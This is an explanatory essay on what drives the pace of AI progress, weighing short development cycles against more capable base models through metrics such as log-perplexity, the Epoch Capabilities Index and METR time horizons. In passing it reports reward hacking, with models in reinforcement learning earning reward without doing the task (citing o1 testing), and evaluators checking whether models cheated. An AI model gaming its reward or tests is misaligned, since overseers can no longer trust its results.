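# Shorter Development Cycles or More Capable Models: What Drives the Pace of AI Progress

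## What is being compared

The pace of AI progress is how much capability artificial intelligence systems gain in a given period of calendar time. These systems have improved quickly for several years, and researchers disagree about why. Some emphasize short development cycles, since a laboratory can build, test and replace a model in months, while educating a person takes about twenty years. Others emphasize how far each model surpasses the last or how efficiently it learns. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and part arises because people use "cycle" for at least four different lengths of time and "capability" for at least three different things.

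### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek begin developing one with small experiments. To test an idea, such as a change to the network's design or to the mix of training data, a researcher trains one small model with the change and one without it, then compares the two. Researchers test the changes that help again at larger scale, and use those that still help in the next frontier model.

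The next stage is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it would give the right token a higher probability. The result is a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, summarized the whole process as building a large computer, pretraining a model on it, and then using other techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities. According to figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 55 days. This took about 2.7 million hours of chip time, equivalent to roughly 2,000 chips running around the clock, while the later training stages took only another 0.1 million chip-hours.

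Those later stages are called post-training. A base model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. By October 2025, every major general-purpose model had gone through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). The share of computation used for this stage varies widely. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used between a tenth as much computation as pretraining and an equal amount.

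Developers, and sometimes outsiders, then test the model. The non-profit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, describes its own procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first learn how the new model behaves and adjust the software that gives it tools. They then launch six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should in theory take a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repair and people must check whether the model cheated, so the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. After testing, developers release the model and use it to help build its successor.

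### Four clocks

The time for one experiment is how long a researcher waits to learn whether an idea works. It can be very short for a small model and far longer for a large one. Training run duration is the calendar time of a single run, such as DeepSeek's 55 days. The gap between new base models includes a large training run and the research, data preparation and hardware work before it. Release cadence is the time between public launches. It can be much shorter than the gap between base models because a company can post-train the same base model repeatedly.

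DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, an updated V3 in March and an updated R1 in May. Epoch AI's notes on computation trace all four to the same pretraining run. The releases came about seven weeks apart on average, but they count as only one base model.

A company can also change how often it releases models without changing its research. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, imagined a laboratory that has a much stronger model while all its rivals have given up. If the laboratory releases that model all at once, a chart that ranks models from worst to best moves up by one place. If it releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model by the same date, the chart shows an unprecedented burst of progress.

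The development cycle is the whole loop from a research idea through experiments, training and testing to a model that can help build the next one, so it is different from each of these four clocks. Speeding up one stage therefore shortens the whole cycle by a smaller percentage. If the cycle takes twelve months and the big training run takes two of them, halving the length of the run saves one month, or about 8% of the cycle.

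### Three meanings of capability

In everyday use, capability means what a model can do, and the relevant measure is the gain from one model to the next. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October 2025, largely without bigger training runs.

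Research ability, by contrast, is the skill of the people and AI systems that develop new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked how often the company's AI agents finished real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35% of the work of launching them. Models are weaker still at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A large gain in a model's test scores can therefore bring a much smaller gain in the research that produces its successor.

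Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. A new model may beat an old one because it trained on ten times as much text, with no improvement in sample efficiency. Developers may also use a more efficient method to reach the old score with less data, so the improvement doesn't appear in the scores.

"Capability drives progress" can be three different claims, depending on what "capability" means. If it means the gain between models, the claim nearly restates that progress is fast. If it means research ability, then capability is a possible cause of progress, and it could make each model better, each cycle shorter, or both. If it means sample efficiency, the claim is about the learning method, and the effect on pace depends on how developers use the advantage.

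### The arithmetic of pace

One identity connects the two sides of the dispute:

*pace of progress = gain per cycle ÷ cycle length*

In a hypothetical laboratory, each new model takes twelve months to develop and scores 12 points higher on a test than the last, a pace of one point a month. If the laboratory cuts the cycle to six months and each model still gains 12 points, the pace doubles to two points a month. But the shorter cycle may leave less time for experiments. If each model then gains only 6 points, the pace stays at one point a month, and if each gains 8, the pace rises by a third. Halving the cycle speeds up progress only if the gain per cycle falls by less than half.

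The gain in the numerator and the time in the denominator have to refer to the same cycle. Dividing the gain between two base models by the time between two releases gives a meaningless rate. When a laboratory starts one generation before finishing the last, the cycle length is the interval between finished generations, which can be shorter than the time any one of them took to develop.

The identity is true by definition, so it can't explain why progress speeds up. A runner's speed always equals stride length times strides per minute, but that doesn't explain why a runner got faster this year. Stronger legs might have changed both numbers. In AI development, the two numbers affect each other. A better model can shorten the next cycle by writing code and running experiments, so its successor arrives sooner and takes over still more of the work. Rodriguez describes this loop in connection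 with Anthropic in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI.) Shorter cycles can also lead to better models, because researchers who get results sooner can try more ideas before they settle the recipe for the next big run, and can apply what they learn from one model to the next one earlier.

A measured change in pace cannot on its own show whether shorter development cycles or more capable models drive progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's improvement at about twice the rate of a year earlier. Halving the cycle length, doubling the gain per cycle, or many combinations of the two would produce that figure, and either change might have caused the other. Assigning credit requires cases where only one of them changed, or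 direct evidence of what the AI systems contributed.

### Measuring the gain

All of this assumes that someone can measure the gain. Researchers use several yardsticks, and each misses something.

**Effective compute** measures what goes into a model, and equals the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory that triples its computation and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the efficiency part from more than 200 model evaluations between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, after two years the same chips can do work that would once have required eight times as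 many. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it omits improvements in post-training. Effective compute also doesn't measure how much more capable the extra input makes a model.

**Log-perplexity**, or pretraining loss, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, these scores correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. These differences look small compared with the differences in what the models can do.

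Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different test data, predicting tokens is not a task anyone cares about, and nobody knows how low the loss can go, since some of any text is unpredictable. Most seriously, the measure omits everything that happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though they are almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

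**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** registers that progress, with GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5.2 at 152. Single benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, tend to saturate within one to three years, Epoch AI notes, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones. The index therefore stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale. The underlying formula is

*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%; a model two units above it scores 88%, and one a unit below it 27%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Models that have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one tie the two together.

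Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale for the index, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the slope matters more than the individual scores. In April 2024, the slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A new model every year that gains 15 points would produce the later slope, as would a new model every six months that gains 7.5. The index underrates highly specialised models, overrates those whose developers optimised for benchmarks, and does not measure anything the benchmarks do not test. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page, scores on Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, are not directly comparable with the public ones because the AECI draws on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks.

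**Time horizon** measures AI ability in human working time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on each task, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 can work unattended for two hours.

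The estimates are rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under 2 hours to over 20, and METR (2026) warned against reading much into small differences between models. The original tasks are also well defined, mostly software problems with automatic marking. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR labelled results above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

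The pace identity refers to a "gain" in capability, which requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvement. Lewis argued that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. The ECI's intervals depend on the assumed shape of the S-curve. Time horizon has real units, but taking them at face value leads to odd results. In the data Lewis used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. Measured in minutes, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3. If each model in a series doubles the previous model's horizon, the gain per cycle is constant when measured in doublings, but it doubles every cycle when measured in minutes. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the models are improving by larger steps.

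## The case that short cycles set the pace

Researchers who credit short cycles care less about the size of each step than about how soon the next one can start. OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024, 99 days after announcing o1, its first such model. *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) reproduces a post in which Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, pointed to that gap and saw "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue." His colleague Jason Wei thought the three months mattered more than o3's performance because they showed how quickly reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning could advance: "Way faster than pretraining paradigm of new model every 1-2 years."

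In the lecture slides *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, Wei called scaling the engine of progress in AI and treated the new kind of training as a second thing to scale, rather than setting speed against scale. The claim about cycles is that laboratories can now advance in quicker steps. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling the broadcaster CNBC that all the laboratories were iterating faster, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Altman attributed part of that month's rush to people returning from their summer holidays.

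### What a finished cycle teaches

Nobody can work out on paper how a new mix of training data will change a very large network, so researchers have to train the network and look at the results. Pachocki made a similar point in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, saying that deep learning relies more on experimentation than mathematics does and that researchers in the field have missed simple insights for years. If researchers can't predict a result, a laboratory that gets it sooner can correct its course sooner.

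More chips are only a partial substitute for more cycles. A laboratory with enough chips can run a hundred experiments at once, but many questions arise only after an earlier one has been answered. In reward hacking, for example, a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, and its developers may not discover the loophole until the model is capable enough to use it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports instances of this from testing o1. OpenAI could hardly have fixed those loopholes before it had a model that found them.

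A toy calculation shows how much extra cycles might help. Suppose a training recipe contains 20 mistakes, and each full cycle lets researchers find and fix a quarter of the remaining ones. About 11 mistakes remain after two cycles, 6 after four, and 2 after eight. A laboratory that completes eight cycles in a year therefore ends with a much cleaner recipe than one that completes two, even if its researchers are no better. The returns shrink with each cycle, so the first four remove about 14 mistakes and the next four remove about 4.

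GPT-4.5 shows the risk of slow feedback, because a developer that bets on one enormous model gets full feedback only after paying for it. OpenAI released this very large model in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times more pretraining computation than the last, but GPT-5, released that summer, used less than GPT-4.5. It is hard to know how much of that reversal came from disappointment and how much from a shortage of chips.

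Customers supply information too. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), described a loop in which better models lead to better products, better products bring more usage, and the company uses what it learns from that usage to improve the system again. A company can't learn from customers' usage of a model until it releases the model, which is one reason a public release can be part of the development cycle.

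### Testing ideas on small models

Most of this learning happens well before a full-size run. Researchers rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computation that goes into training and the loss of the resulting model. In the usual form,

*L = E + A × C^(−α)*

where L is the loss, C is the computation, E is the floor that no model can get below, and A and α are numbers that researchers fit to their results. The part above the floor shrinks by a constant fraction each time computation grows tenfold. Three small runs are therefore enough to sketch a line, and extending the line gives a forecast for a large one.

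Take an invented case in which the excess loss of the current recipe falls by 20% with each tenfold increase. A researcher tries two new ideas at three sizes before anyone commits to a run of 10,000 units:

| Excess loss | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | Forecast at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current recipe | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Idea A | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Idea B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

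Idea B looks best in the smallest test but is harmful at scale. Idea A keeps its 6% advantage throughout, and on this curve the current recipe would need nearly twice the computation to match it. For each idea, the three tests together use about 1% of the computation of the final run. On the chips that took 55 days to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, a run with a hundredth of the computation would take about 13 hours, and one with a thousandth would take about 80 minutes.

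The forecasts can fail because some changes behave differently at a size nobody has tried. They are also forecasts of loss, and a laboratory can predict a model's loss quite well without knowing how well the model will code compared with a rival's.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a rare view of rapid small-scale iteration. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed performance target as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Contestants who can see within minutes that an idea has failed can try another the same day. Still, with runs this short, much of the delay comes from human work rather than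 training time. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work, though it considers the figure very uncertain.

### New models from an old base

Small tests shorten the search for a recipe, but a new base model still needs a large run. Reinforcement learning can avoid that run because the laboratory can start from a base model it already has. This saved considerable computing power in 2025. Writing for Transformer, You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of that year. Continuing the old GPT trend with a pretraining run of 10^27 arithmetic operations would have occupied about half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

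OpenAI's reasoning models are the standard example of the cheaper route. GPT-4o was the foundation for both o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The next step came in December. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, noted the scores as OpenAI presented them:

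| Test | o1 | o3 preview |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1,891 | 2,727 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 32% | 75.7% to 87.5% |

By the usual rating formula, a competitor with an 836-point lead should win about 99 times in 100. In mathematics, o1's 83.3% matches the score OpenAI had reported in September for a majority vote over 64 attempts, so it is comparable to o3's score only if o3 was scored the same way.

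The puzzle result was the most striking, but it has held up least well. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the lower score used 6 samples per puzzle and the higher one 1,024, and that OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the benchmark's public training set. The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different model from the preview. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. At high effort it failed to return answers to most of the puzzles. The released model therefore improved on o1's best score by about 21 points over seven months, while the preview had improved on it by 44 to 56 points in three months.

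The starting date is also open to dispute. Rumours of a reasoning prototype at OpenAI, first called Q* and later Strawberry, go back to November 2023. If they were right, the company had been working on the method for most of a year before it announced o1, and the 99 days measure only the time between two announcements. Brown and Wei could reply that this helps their case, since OpenAI needed a long time to build the first model with a new method but could then build the second quickly.

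More than speed changed between o1 and o3. OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both the computation used for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at the time of use tenfold. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, a useful gain but much less dramatic than the rise in test scores.

Short steps of this kind continued in late 2025, when GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 by four weeks. It raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 17.6% to 52.9%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, but gained under 4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Progress has generally been uneven across tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems with tight limits on attempts and tools, and suggested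 that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. The data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

Base models have since started to matter again. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributed the steep improvement in pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. Quick updates can take a laboratory a long way on one base model, but OpenAI was also spending years on the next one.

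### Why software moves before hardware

AI progress also depends on better chips and on more of them, and both come slowly. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, compares the delays in three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The estimates of speed-up concern a future in which AI does the research work itself:

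| Loop | What has to happen before an improvement pays off | Initial speed-up from automation |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Train a new leading model, about 3 months; much less for fine-tuning | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Fit the new design into existing factories and print a stock of chips, many months | 2 to 4 times with a narrow AI designer working at 100 times human speed |
| Chip production | Build new factories, years | Probably the smallest |

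Forethought calls the software range very speculative, and the chip figures come from interviews about chip design. The order of the delays is better supported, because a laboratory can use a better training algorithm in its next run, while a better chip must first be manufactured in quantity. Forethought also expects AI to take over software work sooner than the chip industry's work, because software work is entirely virtual, less varied, and has more data online to learn from.

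The broadest support for the short-cycle view is that if progress comes from several kinds of improvement, the kind with the shortest delay can be repeated most often. In three years, a laboratory could complete twelve three-month software cycles, while a chip designer completed four nine-month cycles and a builder completed one factory. But the cycles are not independent, because researchers test software ideas on chips. The time needed for experiments and training also limits how much even a vast AI workforce could speed up the software cycle.

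### How short cycles compound

The number of development cycles matters most if each improvement builds on the last. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect this in a summary that Mowshowitz quoted: clever ideas improve models, and improved models are better at coming up with clever ideas.

Let each cycle multiply capability by (1 + g), where g is the proportional gain. One cycle turns a starting level K into K(1 + g). The second multiplies that result again, giving K(1 + g)², and after n cycles in a year the level is

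*K × (1 + g)^n*

If g is 10%, two cycles a year raise capability by 21%, four by 46% and twelve by 214%. Doubling the number of cycles squares the yearly multiplier. The formula works only for quantities that can be meaningfully multiplied, such as effective compute or the speed of a training program. It doesn't work for scores on the Epoch index, because the index's zero is arbitrary. If each cycle in the three-year comparison above brings a 20% gain, the formula gives a factor of 8.9 for software, 2.1 for chip design and 1.2 for factories.

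The speedrun fits the formula well. Its 82 steps made training 33 times faster, an average gain of 4.4% per step. If gains of that size had each been added to the original speed instead of compounding, training would have become less than 5 times faster.

The calculation holds g constant as n rises, but a laboratory may gain less per cycle when its cycles are shorter. The benefit of extra cycles depends on how quickly g falls. Suppose a laboratory could achieve a 40% gain in one yearly cycle, and that dividing the year into n cycles also divides the gain by n. The yearly multiplier is then (1 + 0.4/n)^n, which is 1.40 for one cycle, 1.46 for four and 1.48 for twelve, and approaches about 1.49 as n grows, so extra cycles add little. If the gain per cycle falls more slowly, to 20% with four cycles, the multiplier is 2.07, and the extra cycles more than double the yearly gain.

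Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect some fall. If this stage began at 1% of the computation used for pretraining, two tenfold increases like the one between o1 and o3 would bring it level with pretraining, and a third would bring it to ten times that amount. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used between 10% and 100% as much computation as its pretraining. This suggests that by 2025 some laboratories had already used up much of the room to scale reinforcement learning while it was still small relative to pretraining.

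Overlapping cycles weaken the argument in another way. If two teams each need six months to develop a model and start three months apart, their laboratory finishes four models a year, but neither team can build on the other's half-finished model. Each new model therefore improves on the one two releases earlier. With a gain of 20% per cycle, the year's multiplier is 1.2², or 1.44, rather than the 1.2⁴, or 2.07, that four successive cycles would give. The teams can recover some of the difference by sharing experimental results during development.

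### Smaller pieces of the same progress

The main objection is that developers may be cutting the same yearly progress into smaller pieces, so that g falls as fast as n rises. The journalist Mark Sullivan made the commercial version of this objection in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), pointing out that one major model can yield a range of cheaper or more specialised ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for instance, brought the advances of GPT-6 Astra to everyday use at lower cost. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that laboratories also time their releases to keep market share, win corporate customers and shape investors' expectations.

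This is a good answer to anyone who infers faster progress from more frequent releases, but a weaker one to Brown and Wei, who focus on how quickly a laboratory can turn one model into a better one. Slicing the same progress into more releases would also leave the total gain over a fixed period unchanged, whereas that total rose with the 2024 speed-up on the Epoch index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* noted that the speed-up came at roughly the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

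So slicing cannot be the full explanation, though the new method may have raised the total simply by making each step larger. OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and o1 and o3 then passed 30% and 50% within a year. ARC Prize attributed o3's result to a new kind of system that no amount of extra computation could have produced from GPT-4, and concluded that "further progress is about new ideas."

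## The case that more capable models set the pace

OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 and several smaller updates between spring 2024 and spring 2026. Yet when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Pachocki told the press that the last two years had been "surprisingly slow", according to Natural 20's *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* (2026). On the view that Pachocki represents, a company can release a dozen models without making much progress if their base models are about equally good. Advancing the frontier requires a better base model, and building one takes more computation, better algorithms or better data.

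### Why better prediction brings new abilities

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program that predicts a text well can store it in little space, because it only has to record what it fails to predict. To predict well, a network has to learn the regularities behind the text. Knowing how to multiply helps it predict what follows "37 × 24 =", and some understanding of a proof helps it predict the next line. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team reasoned the same way and used the idea to explain why small improvements in loss can greatly change a model's behaviour.

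Small differences in loss also add up over a passage. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a log-perplexity 0.15 per token lower than GPT-4's on OpenAI's code. Over a hundred tokens, that difference comes to 15, so the model gives a typical passage of that length about three million (e^15) times the probability that GPT-4 did.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki matched levels of loss to abilities. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, which prompted OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at losses below 0.80. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only with the model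 at a loss of 0.76. Answers to questions that staff had long thought about then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

Steady improvement can produce a sudden result like this when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 2% of such proofs. At 99% it completes 13%, at 99.5% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 82%. A laboratory could release several models as per-step accuracy rose from 90% to 98% and see hardly any finished proofs, then see many after one more upgrade. Better post-training could also produce this jump, though, because the calculation is the same however the model became more reliable.

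Research may work like mathematics here. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably make many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027, by finding simple ideas that people have missed. One model that could do this would matter more than any number of extra releases, because it would help build the better base models that follow.

Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI identified each threshold only after passing it, so the thresholds are weaker evidence than they first seem. Mowshowitz pointed out that everything about the models tends to improve over time, so lower loss and better mathematics could arrive together without one causing the other. A fair test would apply the same post-training to an older and a newer base model and compare them on the same problems.

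Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Pachocki also expects models at that level to be harder to audit, and proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, defined partly by perplexity, until methods for monitoring AI had improved by a specified amount.

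The significance of a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 depends on the lowest possible loss, which is unknown. If that floor is 0.60, the drop would halve the remaining distance to it, much as the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 did. If the floor is 0.30, it would cover only about a sixth of the remaining distance.

### Three flat years and a steep one

The test data is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with the company's own loss curve and an analysis of both. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the values that Kaplan used for four of OpenAI's models, which fill much of the gap between GPT-4 and the models of 2026:

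| Model | Release | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | around 0.82 |
| First model to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 2026 | about 0.76 |

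The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08. Over the next 25 months, from GPT-4 to o3, it fell by about 0.008, an average of less than 0.003 for each of GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The much larger GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss, but GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level in December 2025. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol then lowered the loss by nearly 0.06, about seven times the entire drop from GPT-4 to o3. The loss stayed almost level through many releases, so the number of releases did not determine how fast base models improved.

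Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) measured the change for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates, leaving out its unreleased internal model, and fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, a laboratory with a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window in about five to six months.

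The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the slope before the break. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The first line therefore averages one large drop and a long plateau. The loss fell almost 40 times as fast in 2026 as it did during the plateau between GPT-4 and o3, but less than three times as fast as its average rate over the full four years or so, in which it fell from 0.99 to 0.76. All three comparisons show an acceleration, but its size is uncertain, and the steep line covers less than a year.

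A sevenfold change in loss doesn't necessarily mean a sevenfold change in capability. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about twofold, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### How far to trust the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Developers have increasingly emphasized code, and a model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving at anything else. The test data is also limited, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

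Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against the worry that code gives a misleading picture in general. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all dated after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and the choice of set barely changed the results. OpenAI's own training data could still resemble its test data unusually closely.

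A different problem is that OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and the new one cuts it into 96, a model with a loss of 0.91 per token under the old tokenizer has a total loss of 91. An equally good model using the new tokenizer has the same total loss but averages 0.95 per token, because there are fewer tokens. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the curve shows, and the switch accounts for part of the plateau. The correction would make the earlier decline steeper and METR's ratio smaller, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

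Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the original text, so the result doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Microsoft did not need the conversion for MAI-2 Base, because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman placed in the same range as the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

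The MAI-2 result, the cleanest comparison between two companies so far, offers a way to test the capability view. If base models set the pace, Microsoft should be able to turn MAI-2 Base into a model about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the finished models differ widely, post-training must account for much of the difference.

### Why scaling laws point to a slowdown

The scaling laws that researchers use to forecast large training runs also imply diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss follows a power law in model size, data and computation. Suppose a model's loss is 0.90 and cannot fall below 0.60, and each year's growth in effective compute removes 20% of the remaining gap. The loss then falls by 0.060 in the first year, 0.048 in the second and 0.038 in the third. Steady growth in effective compute therefore reduces the loss by less each year, and the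 loss can fall faster only if that growth speeds up.

Training computation grew about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which came out nearly three years apart, or about fivefold a year. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that it was growing four- to fivefold a year for frontier models in general, partly because training runs were getting longer. Not all models have kept to that trend. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less, whereas the old GPT trend would have reached 10^27 in 2025.

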